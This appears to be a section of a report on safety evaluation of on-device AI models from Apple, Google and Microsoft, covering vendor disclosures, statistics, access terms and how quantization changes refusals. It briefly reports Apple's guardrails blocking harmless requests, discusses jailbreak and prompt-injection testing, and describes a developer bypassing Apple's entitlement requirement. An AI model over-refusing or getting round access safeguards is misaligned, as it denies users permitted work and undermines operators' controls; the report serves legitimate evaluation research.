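Microsoft's platform card for Phi Silica is meant to help developers judge the model, but in it Microsoft states that Phi Silica has no publicly released evaluation metrics. Microsoft says it checks how the model responds to sensitive or harmful themes and whether the filter settings behave as expected. The card doesn't include how many prompts Microsoft used, who judged the answers or how many were bad. Without these details, it is only a statement that testing took place, which would rank low on Chung and Badhe's evidence scale.

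Microsoft advises app developers to try different filter levels and watch for false blocks, but it does not publish how much harmful content each level stops or how many harmless requests it rejects. Each developer has to measure these rates alone, and most will probably keep the default.

Microsoft also wrote a transparency note when it extended Phi Silica to PCs without a dedicated AI chip. The note is more open about risk, warning that the model may be susceptible to prompt injection and to jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its rules), and that filters "mitigate but do not eliminate this risk". It leaves much of the safety work to developers, who are to carry out red teaming, look for bias in every supported language, monitor how often the filter triggers, and build a way to switch the model off if it proves unsafe.

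According to the note, output quality is the same on both kinds of PC because the weights are the same, and the filter behaves identically. This is an inference from the design, with no test results to support it. The note also says that only PCs with the AI chip can compress long prompts. If compression loses a detail, the two kinds of PC could summarize the same long email differently. A tester with one of each can check by running the same prompts on both.

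### Google

Google's developer documentation for Gemini Nano describes safeguards but not how often they fail, and the scores Google published in 2025 for its single-task interfaces measure quality, not safety. The closest document on safety testing is the model card for Gemma 4, the open-weight family that Google based Gemini Nano 4 on.

The card covers categories such as dangerous content, sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment. Google reports major improvements over earlier Gemma models and few policy violations, but doesn't give the violation rate or the number of prompts. It ran the tests without safety filters, so at least the results clearly concern the model alone.

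These results do not apply directly to a phone. Gemini Nano 4 runs behind filters, which should stop some of what Gemma 4 lets through. Compression, adapters and any further training could raise or lower the rate. Still, anyone can download Gemma 4 and test Google's description with their own prompts, which nobody outside Apple can do with the weights of AFM 3 Core.

### The documents side by side

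| Document | Safety figure | Prompts | Graders | Filter | What Google, Apple or Microsoft tested | Version | Can an outsider rerun it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2024 post and report | Violation rates; "over 99%" for summaries | Adversarial, from Apple; number unclear | People | Unclear | Base model; summarization adapter | First generation | No |
| Apple, 2025 report | No violation rate | By feature and language; number unclear | People inside and outside Apple; automatic | Unclear | Models and features | Second generation | No |
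| Apple, June 2026 post | None | Red teaming; number not given | In-house people, for quality only | Not stated | Models and features | Third generation, before release | No |
| Microsoft, platform card | None | Sensitive themes; number not given | Not stated | Settings checked | Model and built-in text skills | Not given | No |
| Microsoft, transparency note | None | None; leaves tests to developers | None | Recommends keeping it on | No test reported | Not given | Nothing to rerun |
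| Google, Gemini Nano developer pages | None | None | None | Described | No safety test reported | Several | Nothing to rerun |
| Google, Gemma 4 model card | In words only | Google's own; number not given | People and automatic | Off | Open models | Gemma 4 | Only with other prompts |

### What a violation rate leaves out

A violation rate depends heavily on the mix of prompts. A model that fails on 1 percent of easy prompts and 40 percent of hard ones would fail 4.9 percent of the time on a test with 900 easy prompts and 100 hard ones (49 failures). With 500 of each, it would fail 20.5 percent of the time (205 failures). A low rate alone could therefore mean that the model is safe or that the test was easy. Comparing two models on the same prompts helps, but the size of the gap between them can still depend on the mix.

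The denominator can also change within a single document. In its June 2026 post, Apple reports that people preferred AFM 3 Core for text on 45.6 percent of all prompts. For images, it reports that they preferred the new model more than 61 percent of the time, but this figure excludes cases where they had no preference. Excluding those cases for text as well would raise the 45.6 percent to about 66 percent. Someone who compared 45.6 with 61 would wrongly conclude that the model had improved more on images than on text.

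Hidden instructions affect a model's safety score at least as much as the test prompts do. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives results for a small security model on HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 adversarial prompts. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text), the model passed 54.25 percent of the tests and failed 183. An appropriate system prompt raised the pass rate to 93 percent, with 28 failures, and what the report calls the combined system reached 98.25 percent, with 7. A vendor could publish any of these figures as the model's score, and an app that sent its own instructions might get a different one.

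A vendor's score on even a well-known public benchmark is hard to check if the vendor doesn't explain how it ran the test. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes an attempt to check Apple's scores for its server model on a test of knowledge and reasoning. With five worked examples in each prompt, a common method, the model did noticeably worse than Apple had reported. When asked to reason step by step, with no examples, it scored between Apple's 2024 and 2025 figures. Apple had not explained how it prompted the model, and the outside testers suspected that differences in set-up caused most of the gap. A safety score would be hard to check for the same reason, and also because the vendor's safety test prompts are private.

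### Filtered and unfiltered models

Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 20 percent of test prompts and model B to 10 percent. A's vendor adds a filter that catches nine in ten of the harmful answers, so A's published rate falls to 2 percent. If the vendor then tests a downloaded copy of B without a filter, B's rate will be five times A's, but only because of the filter. The same filter would bring B's rate down to 1 percent.

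On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark that updates its prompts, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because moderation in the companies' interfaces blocked every attack prompt before the model ran. The other models scored between 0.17 and 0.89, where 1 means that a model refused everything. The perfect scores are good news for people who use those services, but they don't measure how the two models would have answered.

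Apple's 2024 chart may have the same flaw. Apple's products filter both input and output, while an open model normally comes without a filter. It is unclear from Apple's post whether its filters were on during the test. If they were, Apple's model had an unfair advantage. Turning them off would have made the comparison fairer, but the rates would then not reflect a safeguard that Apple's users had.

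The filtered rate is the right one for judging a product because it is closest to what people get. Evaluators should also ask for the rate without the filter, which shows how much harm gets through if the filter fails, and how often the filter blocks harmless prompts.

### Zero failures in 300 trials

A vendor that reports no failures in 300 trials has not shown that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

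p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1 percent. This is the upper 95 percent bound. A model with a higher failure rate than that would have failed at least once in more than 95 percent of such tests. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

Lower failure rates remain quite possible. A model that fails once in 200 trials on average would complete 300 trials without a failure 22 percent of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 would do so 74 percent of the time. If a feature writes 10 million summaries a day, one failure in 1,000 means 10,000 bad summaries. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

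The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the kind of use being assessed. If the 300 prompts are really 30 questions in ten wordings each, the bound could rise to nearly 10 percent. Testing 300 ordinary requests also provides little evidence about how the model would handle an attacker, who can keep changing a prompt until one version works.

The same arithmetic applies to Apple's "over 99%" for summaries, which is missing the number of adversarial examples tested. If Apple used 100, there were no failures, and the true failure rate could be as high as 3 percent. If it used 10,000, there could have been as many as 99 failures, but the upper bound on the true rate would be about 1.2 percent. The larger test would be much stronger evidence despite the greater number of failures.

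### The case for private test sets

Vendors have good reasons not to publish their test prompts. Public prompts can end up in training data, and a model may then do well because it has learned the test. A list of attacks and their results would show attackers which ones work. Vendors may also lack the right to release some of the material. Apple's summarization tests, for example, drew on licensed and proprietary text.

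There is some evidence that testing with old public prompts overstates how safe models are. *AIR-BENCH Live* tested 14 models on its new prompts and on the 2024 set. Scores were on average 0.06 lower on the new prompts, and DeepSeek V3.2's was 0.20 lower. The new prompts may be harder, so this does not prove that models had learned the old ones. Either way, a vendor that relied on the 2024 prompts would usually have reported a better score.

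These reasons justify keeping the prompts private, but they don't justify withholding the number of prompts, the number of failures, the categories, or whether the filter was on. Publishing those details would hardly help an attacker. Grading rules are slightly more sensitive because they can reveal where a policy is lenient, but a summary of them would be enough for most readers.

A vendor could also release a sample of the prompts and keep the rest private, or report its score on a public benchmark next to its private result. Readers could tell from a large gap between the two scores that the choice of prompts mattered. Pandey and colleagues released the test items from their audit of Apple's model, so others can rerun the audit after an update. For prompts too dangerous to publish, a vendor could let an independent tester run the private set under a confidentiality agreement and publish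 the counts.

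## Getting access and permission to test

Outsiders can test a system model without the vendor's help, because Apple, Google and Microsoft all let app developers send prompts to their models. Each developer interface has contract terms, and each lets the tester control some parts of the system but hides the rest. Apple's terms make safety testing awkward because they restrict both prompts meant to produce harmful content and software that sends prompts automatically.

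### Apple's developer tools

In June 2025, Apple opened its Foundation Models framework to apps written in Swift, its programming language. Apps can use the framework to prompt the on-device model, which Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) places "at the core of Apple Intelligence". A tester can write the instructions and the prompt, choose the sampling method, and give the model tools, which are app functions it can call. Apple withholds the weights, the inner workings of the safety filter, and the instructions and adapters behind its own features.

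MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Apple added image prompts and access to server models, including those from other companies, such as Claude and Gemini. Developers with fewer than two million first-time App Store downloads can use Apple's models on Private Cloud Compute for free. A tester who borrows someone else's app therefore has to check which model it calls.

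Apple's *Build AI-powered scripts with the fm CLI and Python SDK* introduces two simpler tools, the fm command and a Python SDK. The fm command comes with macOS 27. Typing "fm respond" and a prompt into the Mac's Terminal gets an answer from the on-device model, or from Private Cloud Compute if the tester adds an option. Other options set the instructions, attach an image or force the answer into a fixed format. A fixed format can distort a safety test, because a model that would otherwise have refused may have no field for the refusal.

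The other tool is a package for Python, the language most machine-learning researchers use. It needs a Mac with an Apple chip, Python 3.10 or later, and Xcode, Apple's program for building apps. Xcode 27 also has an Evaluations framework, which lets Swift developers rescore a feature each time they change it.

In the same session, an Apple engineer uses the Python package to compare three sets of instructions for a grocery app that predicts the user's next order, and a server model grades the results. The most detailed instructions led to fewer unwanted items in the cart, but also to more missing items and a high rate of errors. Such errors can occur when a prompt exceeds the model's input limit. Safety testers face the same limit, so long instructions leave less room for the text they are testing.

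The fm command and the Python package run only on Macs. Results from a Mac may not hold for most supported iPhones, because the Mac may run AFM 3 Core Advanced, which those iPhones can't. Testing an iPhone requires writing a Swift app and installing it on the phone.

Apps normally need an entitlement, a permission that Apple grants, to use Private Cloud Compute. Daring Fireball's *TwoMillionKit* (2026) describes how the developer Guilherme Rambo got around this. Mac apps can run command-line tools, so he had an AI model write a package that passes an app's requests to one called fm. The package doesn't work in Mac App Store apps, because their sandbox blocks it.

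A large test on Apple's servers may still exceed a usage limit. 9to5Mac reported in September 2026 that Apple planned to limit use of its server-based features, including use by developers' apps through Private Cloud Compute, and to sell increased access. Apple gave no figures, so a tester can't predict how long 5,000 prompts would take.

### Android and Windows

Google's ML Kit Prompt API, released in October 2025, lets an Android app send Gemini Nano any prompt, whereas the older ML Kit interfaces each do one task. Testers can set how random the output is, and they can make a run easier to repeat by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random choices. The safety filters stay on, and Google doesn't show their scores.

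Google's documentation lists limits that affect large tests. The app must be in the foreground, so the phone can't do anything else during a run, and each app has a quota. The interface also doesn't work on phones with an unlocked bootloader. Security researchers often unlock the bootloader, which controls what software a phone starts with, to inspect the system. A team that wants to both inspect the system and prompt the model needs two phones.

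The AICore Developer Preview gives developers early access to new versions of Gemini Nano. It was the first way to try Nano 4 on a phone, months before Samsung sold phones with it. Testers can use the preview to build and debug a test, but they have to repeat the test on the released model before drawing conclusions about what people use.

The Windows AI APIs give apps access to Phi Silica. In 2025, Microsoft classed Phi Silica as a "limited access feature", so developers had to request a token to unlock it for their apps. Microsoft lets developers adjust the safety filter within limits, so testers can compare filter levels without breaking any rules. Phi Silica's short input limit rules out tests with long documents.

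### Operating the finished feature

None of these interfaces gives access to features such as notification summaries, so testers have to use those features as a customer would. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* tested Apple's editing options this way. For notification summaries, a tester could send invented messages from one phone to another and photograph what appears on the lock screen.

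Sending 500 messages by hand, at one minute each, takes more than eight hours. Interface automation is faster because a program presses the buttons and copies the text from the screen. Apple, Google and Microsoft supply tools for this, which developers normally use to test their own apps.

A missing summary is especially hard to interpret when the tester can't see inside the feature. The filter may have blocked it, the system may have skipped the message as too short, or the phone may have been busy. Developer interfaces usually return an error then, so it helps to run the same messages through both the feature and the developer interface, even though the two are not the same system.

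### A test run in outline

The steps are much the same on all three systems when the tester uses a developer interface.

1. Load the prompts from a file, each with an identifier and a category.
2. Fix the instructions and settings, and save them with the results.
3. Open a new session for each prompt.
4. Call the model and save the full answer or the full error, including its details.
5. Save the time and the version details with each result.
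6. Grade the answers after the run, under written rules.

Errors need the most care because miscounting them can inflate the block rate. Suppose 500 prompts produce 442 answers, 38 filter blocks, 14 rate-limit errors and 6 errors for excessive length. A tester who counts every error as a block would report a block rate of 11.6 percent (58 of 500). The correct rate is 7.9 percent (38 of the 480 prompts the system processed).

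A rate limit is easy to mistake for a safety block. In a post on the Apple Developer Forums, a developer describes sending four requests, 30 seconds apart, from a browser extension and reaching a rate limit that the system reported as a safety guardrail error. Rerunning blocked prompts more slowly helps to tell the two apart, but one rerun isn't enough, because the filter may block the same prompt inconsistently. In another thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a developer using Private Cloud Compute on iOS 27 reports this happening with identical, harmless requests for song analysis. A reply there asks developers to include their language and region when they report a block, because these influence the guardrails.

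### Apple's developer agreement

Developers accept the *Apple Developer Program License Agreement* when they join Apple's programme. AppleMagazine's *Apple Developer Program License Agreement Changes After WWDC26* (2026) reports that the latest revision, dated June 8, 2026, changed the terms for using Apple's models. Several of Apple's conditions could affect safety research.

| Section | What the developer agrees to | Tests it could affect |
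|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Use Apple's developer software only to develop or test the developer's own apps and related products | A study of the model with no app behind it |
| 2.6 | Not decompile, reverse engineer or decrypt the software, except where the law overrides this ban | Extracting the weights or the filter |
| 3.2, item 8 | Not prompt for harmful content | Most adversarial tests |
| 3.2, item 8 | Not use output to train or improve another AI model | Training an automatic grader on the answers |
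| 3.2, item 8 | Not access Apple's models by program "except as expressly permitted" | Automated runs |
| 3.3.1(A) | Not call private interfaces from an app | Calling the adapter behind Apple's own summaries |
| 3.3.11(A) | Follow the acceptable use requirements and maintain "reasonable guardrails" | Tests that weaken or bypass safeguards |

None of these clauses has an exception for safety research. Universities can join the programme and let students use the software, but the same restrictions apply.

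The ban on harmful prompts is the most serious obstacle. It covers prompts that the developer intends to generate harmful content, and prompts that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, will do so. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 requests for help with self-harm and gets 12 harmful answers. The tester can argue that the aim was to find out whether the model would refuse. Rerunning those 12 prompts after an update, to check whether Apple has fixed the problem, is harder to defend because the tester knows what they produced last time.

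A developer can reasonably argue that section 3.3.11(A) supports testing a real app with hostile prompts, because Apple requires developers to maintain guardrails and they can hardly know whether those guardrails work without trying to break them. An academic who builds an app only to study the model has a weaker case, because Apple defines an "Application" as software intended for distribution under the developer's own brand, and a private test program may not qualify.

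Apple encourages some automated testing, which makes the ban on programmatic access less of a problem. Apple's *Foundation Models SDK for Python* lists running batches of prompts to evaluate app features as a use of the package, so Apple is unlikely to treat that use as forbidden. But the permission concerns the features of Swift apps, and it doesn't clearly extend to auditing Apple's model for its own sake.

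The legal notice for fm contains the same restriction. A developer quotes it in *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?* and asks about a mode that lets other programs on the same Mac send requests to fm. The thread shows no answer from Apple. Rambo's package raises the same question, because fm accepting an app's requests doesn't prove that Apple has permitted them.

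The acceptable use requirements are a separate document, which Apple can update without changing the agreement, so testers should save a dated copy before a run. Apple can also withdraw services and entitlements at any time without notice, so a long study on Private Cloud Compute could end halfway through.

### Terms for ordinary users

People who test only finished features may never sign the developer agreement, but other terms still apply. The Apple Intelligence Usage Terms of September 2026 let Apple restrict, throttle or suspend "automated" use, as well as excessive, abusive, fraudulent or illegal use. Apple may judge use by its volume, frequency, complexity, demand on the system and patterns.

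This isn't a complete ban on automation. Apple's own Shortcuts app, which lets users chain actions together, can call two of the server models. The terms cover everything Apple's foundation models power, apparently including on-device features, though most of the factors make more sense for a shared server. A tester who uses a program to press buttons risks losing access partway through the test, and should record any sudden rise in errors as possible throttling.

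Apple states in its operating-system licence that it licenses the software and does not sell it, so owning a phone doesn't determine what the owner may do with the model. Agyemang and colleagues used their own devices, publicly distributed firmware and a public jailbreak for their census of Apple's smaller models, and did not pass on any weights. These precautions are sensible but don't remove the contractual ban on reverse engineering. Whether the law overrides that ban depends on the country and the purpose.

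### Google's and Microsoft's terms

Google comes closer to offering an exemption. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (December 2024) bans getting around safety filters, but Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Because Google decides, researchers can't rely on an exception in advance. Google's general terms of service have also banned jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection since May 2024, except within its own safety and bug-testing programmes, which usually wouldn't cover an independent audit of Gemini Nano.

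Microsoft's Windows licence forbids reverse engineering and working around technical limits, except where the law allows it. Since 2023, the *Microsoft Services Agreement* has also banned using its AI services to discover the components of the underlying models. That agreement covers Microsoft's consumer services, and it is less clear how it applies to an app that calls Phi Silica on the user's own PC. Microsoft promises not to sue researchers who follow the rules of its bug bounty programmes, which pay for reports of security flaws. A cruel or biased answer is usually not a security flaw, so the promise may not protect someone who finds such an answer.

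### Enforcement so far

There seems to be no public case of Apple, Google or Microsoft acting against someone for testing a system model. Pandey and colleagues published their audit of Apple's model, and CyCraft published its tests of a beta version, without any reported reprisal.

Apple has acted against security researchers in other circumstances. In 2011, it expelled Charlie Miller from its developer programme after he placed an app in the App Store to demonstrate a flaw in the iPhone's security. In 2019, it sued Corellium, which sells virtual iPhones to security researchers. Courts largely accepted Corellium's defence that its copying of iOS was fair use, and the companies settled in 2023. These cases show that a researcher can lose an account quickly and that a legal defence can take years. They don't show what Apple would do about a list of prompts, because Miller had put an app with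 a hidden capability in a public store and Corellium was selling a product.

Little is known about how AI companies enforce their rules in general. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that ten leading developers all published their permitted and prohibited uses but gave little information about how they put those policies into practice. There is also no public record of people who read the terms and decided not to run a test.

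### Is access through prompts enough?

Even with full permission, a tester who can only send prompts will miss problems. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares this "black-box" access with two alternatives. White-box access lets auditors examine a model's weights and internal activity and retrain the model. Outside-the-box access gives them information about how the developer built and tested the system, such as its training data, documentation and internal results.

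White-box access, which includes the model's weights, makes it easier to find failures. A tester can calculate which small changes to a prompt would most increase the probability of a harmful answer, instead of searching by trial and error. The tester can also retrain the model slightly to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only made the model less likely to show it, and can test the model and the filter separately.

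Agyemang and colleagues gained direct access to 155 of Apple's compiled models by converting them into a form they could load and test. When they inserted invisible characters into 20 text messages, the best-performing message filter classified 13 of them differently. Without direct access, a tester could have found the same weakness by sending messages to a locked phone, but probably much more slowly. The models were small and task-specific, so the result doesn't show how the language model would respond.

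Chung and Badhe similarly conclude that an outside privacy auditor who relies on planted markers, network traffic and changes in storage can establish only a lower bound on what goes wrong. To establish more, the auditor would need internal logs of what the system retrieved and what it refused to retrieve.

Vendors have reasons to limit access. Weights are expensive to produce, and a competitor could copy them. An attacker could use the weights to develop prompts that work on millions of phones, and detailed knowledge of a filter makes it easier to evade. Casper and colleagues propose ways to reduce these risks, including supervised access on the vendor's premises, interfaces that run an auditor's calculations without releasing the weights, and confidentiality agreements.

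The security argument for secrecy is also weaker for an on-device model than for one in a data centre, because the vendor has already put a copy on every supported device, where a determined attacker can try to extract it. A ban on reverse engineering is more likely to stop law-abiding evaluators than attackers.

Testing with prompts alone, without access to the model's weights, is still enough for many purposes. A harmful answer is a valid finding however the tester obtained it, and a stranger who sends a malicious email doesn't have the weights either. Black-box tests like these can estimate how often a feature fails on a stated set of inputs, but they are much weaker evidence that no one could make it fail.

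Apple has given outsiders more than prompt access in two areas. They can inspect the software of Private Cloud Compute in a research environment that Apple provides, but this environment is for checking privacy and security promises, not the model's answers. Apple also offered developers a toolkit, which included model files, for training adapters for its 2025 on-device model. The toolkit's agreement allows adapters only for purposes that meet Apple's acceptable use requirements, so it isn't a general licence to study the model.

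### A safe harbor for testers

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) propose addressing the contract problem with two voluntary commitments from AI companies. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows rules for avoiding harm and disclosing flaws responsibly. The second, a technical safe harbor, is a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

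The idea comes from computer security, where many companies already promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly. Longpre and colleagues argue that company-run access programmes are a poor substitute, because a company can choose researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. They suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, or that companies could offer suspended researchers a fair appeal.

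The proposed protection depends on conduct, so someone who spreads the harmful output or ignores the disclosure rules would lose it. This helps answer an objection companies can raise, that anyone caught making harmful content would claim to be a researcher. Such claims are hard for a chatbot company to assess because it has to judge an account from its prompts. Vetting also makes false claims harder, but it excludes some independent testers.

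For system models that run on the device, a vendor's promise not to sue testers matters more than a promise not to suspend or throttle their accounts. The reverse is true for models that run on servers. The vendor probably won't know about an offline test until the tester publishes the results, and suspending the tester's account can't stop the test by then. On Private Cloud Compute, Apple can throttle or cut off a run before the tester has any results.

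Progress since 2024 has been limited. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting generative AI research from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption would not change. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, published a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI research that its customers can adopt. But Apple's revised agreement of June 2026 still bans harmful prompts without exception.

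In the meantime, the safest way for an evaluator to reduce the risk is to ask the vendor for written permission that names the prompts, devices and dates. An evaluator could also work for an app developer. Apple allows developers to use contractors, so an outside evaluator could test a real app under its developer's account, which fits the licence better than a standalone study. The developer would be responsible to Apple for everything the evaluator did, and the ban on harmful prompts would still apply.

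## Testing compressed models and their open relatives

An evaluator who can't get permission to test a system model, or who needs to examine its internals, can test an open-weight relative instead. For example, Gemma 4 can stand in for Gemini Nano 4, and the evaluator can run it without a filter or a quota. But Google optimizes the phone version further, and compression or extra training could change which requests it refuses, so results from Gemma 4 may not apply to Gemini Nano 4.

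### How a model gets small enough for a phone

One technique is distillation, or training a small model to match the output of a larger one, called the teacher. In ordinary training, the small model learns only from the token that came next in a text. The teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, which gives the small model much more information to learn from. Li and colleagues explain that, for its 2025 on-device model, Apple trained a small model on about 14 trillion tokens, built a larger teacher out of it, and then repeated the last tenth of the small model's training using the teacher's probabilities.

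Another technique is pruning, which removes the parts of a model that matter least. Apple's distillation method made pruning unnecessary in 2025, but AFM 3 Core Advanced uses a variant of it.

Quantization then shrinks the model's 3 billion parameters from 6 GB at 16 bits to 0.75 GB at 2 bits. Apple's model takes slightly more because the table that converts tokens into numbers stays at 4 bits.

At 2 bits, Apple limits each weight to one of four values: −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, multiplied by a scaling factor. If the factor is 0.3, the available values are −0.45, −0.15, 0.15 and 0.45. Suppose one small part of the model multiplies four inputs, each equal to 1, by the weights below and adds the results.

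| | Original | Rounded to 2 bits | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 | +0.12 |
| Weight 2 | 0.04 | 0.15 | +0.11 |
| Weight 3 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Weight 4 | −0.27 | −0.15 | +0.12 |
| Sum | 0.00 | 0.30 | +0.30 |

Most of the errors shift the output in the same direction, so an output that should be 0 becomes 0.30. At 4 bits, sixteen values would cover the same range in steps of 0.06, and no weight would change by more than 0.03.

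Apple rounds the weights during training, a method called quantization-aware training, so training can correct such errors. It might move weight 4 from −0.27 to −0.31, just past the midpoint between two allowed values. The weight would then round to −0.45, and the sum would return to 0.

Apple also trained an adapter to recover some of the lost quality. The finished 2-bit model scored 64.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 67.8 for the 16-bit original. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, it scored 82.3 compared with 85.1. Li and colleagues don't compare the two models on safety, and studies of open models suggest that quality scores are a poor substitute for safety tests.

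### Does compression weaken refusals?

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that compression makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and that using fewer bits makes the problem worse. The paper tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The original model complied with 0.3 percent of harmful requests. After compression with a form of quantization-aware training that used ordinary, harmless conversations, it complied with 15.1 percent at 8 bits, 16.9 percent at 4, 25.4 percent at 3 and 36.9 percent at 2. Rounding to 8 bits changes a model very little, so the jump from 0.3 to 15.1 percent probably came mostly from the extra training. The rise between 4 and 2 bits is better evidence of the effect of compression itself.

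They also tested AWQ, a popular method that rounds the weights of a finished model without retraining it. Under sampling settings chosen to provoke bad answers, the original model complied with 29.8 percent of harmful requests and the 4-bit version with 37.1 percent. The 8-bit version complied with almost as many, 35.5 percent, which is hard to explain by rounding alone.

Apple's method may do less damage because it repeats the model's normal training stages while rounding. Retraining can also repair much of the harm. Chen and colleagues' repair method brought the rate down to 1.8 percent at 4 bits, but only to 12.4 percent at 2 bits.

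Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 compressed versions of six models, none larger than about 7 billion parameters, with less compressed ones. In ten of them, the quality of ordinary answers fell little or not at all, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B made with GPTQ, another common method. Its quality score rose by 8 points, so someone who checked only quality would have approved it. Seven of the ten were made with AWQ or GPTQ. By contrast, Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from the widely used program llama.cpp, changed refusals by less than 3 points in every model.

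Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, compressed Qwen2.5 models with two methods, AWQ and GPTQ, and tested them against 12 kinds of jailbreak attack. The compressed models resisted slightly better than the originals, and AWQ cut the attacks' success by 15.9 percent.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, offers an explanation for such disagreements. Kaya compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit versions, prompt by prompt. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent before compression and 34.8 percent after. In another test, where the model's reply already began as if to comply, Qwen2.5-3B changed in the other direction, producing harmful content in 18.0 percent of cases before compression and 24.2 percent after. Qwen3-4B showed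 no significant change in either test.

The compressed Llama model did better on harmful prompts, but it also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, which made it less useful. A test with only harmful prompts would have missed this drawback.

To find the cause, Kaya added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors to the original Llama and Qwen2.5 models. On average, these hardly changed how often the models complied. Adding the actual rounding errors to the Llama model at half strength produced about half the effect, and reversing their sign seemed to reverse it. The exact pattern of rounding errors therefore matters more than the number of bits, and two 4-bit versions of the same model can behave differently.

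The two 2026 studies illustrate this, because both tested Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that refusals fell by 23 points with AWQ and 21 points with GPTQ. Kaya found almost no change with AWQ, and found that the model complied 5 points less often with GPTQ. The prompts explain some of the gap, since Kadadekar used plain harmful requests and Kaya used disguised ones. But the compressed files also differed, even though the methods had the same names.

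None of these studies tested a model that Apple, Google or Microsoft had compressed for its own operating system. They show that compression can make a model refuse much more or much less often, and that neither the number of bits nor a quality score predicts the change. The best evidence would come from a vendor running the same prompts on its own model before and after compression.

### Bias

The effect on bias varies between models as well. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, compressed four models of 8 and 14 billion parameters to between 3 and 8 bits. One of their tests, BBQ, uses questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer to measure how far the model relies on stereotypes. With AWQ, the bias score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 3.8 to 7.0 at 4 bits and 13.0 at 3 bits. Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.2 both before compression and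 at 3 bits. The 3-bit Llama model had also lost 20 points on MMLU, so its bias may have been part of a general decline. Across the models, stereotyping and unfair decisions tended to increase slightly, while toxic language decreased.

Multiple-choice tests like BBQ can miss bias that appears when a model writes freely. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B at several levels of compression, from about 5 bits per weight down to about 1. At every level, the model refused about 98 percent of directly harmful requests and chose the unbiased answer on BBQ about 97 percent of the time. But an independent AI judge found stereotypes in about a quarter of its answers to open-ended questions in eight languages.

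The evidence is weak for Ferrara's claim that this is a side effect of compression. The independent judge found stereotypes in 24 percent of answers at the mildest compression and 27 percent at the most severe. A smaller judge model found a clearer rise, from 4 to 8 percent, but missed most of the stereotypes the independent judge found. The result is still useful to someone testing a system model, because rewriting letters and suggesting replies are free writing, and a good multiple-choice score is weak evidence of how a model behaves in free writing.

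### Are small models easier to manipulate?

Many small models are easy to manipulate, but size seems to be a minor reason. Wang and colleagues tested 59 open models with up to 5 billion parameters, using 70 harmful questions in 14 categories. Attacks succeeded more than 40 percent of the time on average against 61 percent of the models. Within this group, a model's size had almost no correlation with its average attack success rate (0.11, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

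The comparison also included two larger models. Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers 40.6 percent of the time, and the 4-billion version did so 40.5 percent of the time. StableLM 2 better fits the usual expectation that larger models are safer. When the harmful questions were undisguised, the 12-billion version answered 19 percent of them and the 1.6-billion version answered 76 percent.

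*Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger link with size. Most of the 13 small models it tested refused undisguised harmful requests about as reliably as three larger ones, but jailbreaks usually worked better on the small models. All three larger models were Llama models, so the comparison may partly reflect how Meta trains its models.

Training probably explains more. Wang and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and attacks on it succeeded 29 percent of the time. Attacks succeeded only 7 and 2 percent of the time on two other models of the same size, which were distilled with examples of reasoning about safety. The models differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that a small model can be hard to manipulate if the examples it learns from cover safety.

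A low success rate can also mean that the model is too weak to follow the attack. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models with better general knowledge resisted plain harmful questions better but were more vulnerable to attacks that build up over several turns. Some of the weakest models replied to elaborate attacks with irrelevant text, which counts as a failed attack. An update that makes a system model more capable could make it easier to manipulate, so testers should not assume that attacks that failed on the old version will still fail.

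### One model name, several sizes

Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced is hard to classify by size because it has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Some parameters are always active. The rest are divided into groups called experts, which stay in flash storage until the model uses them.

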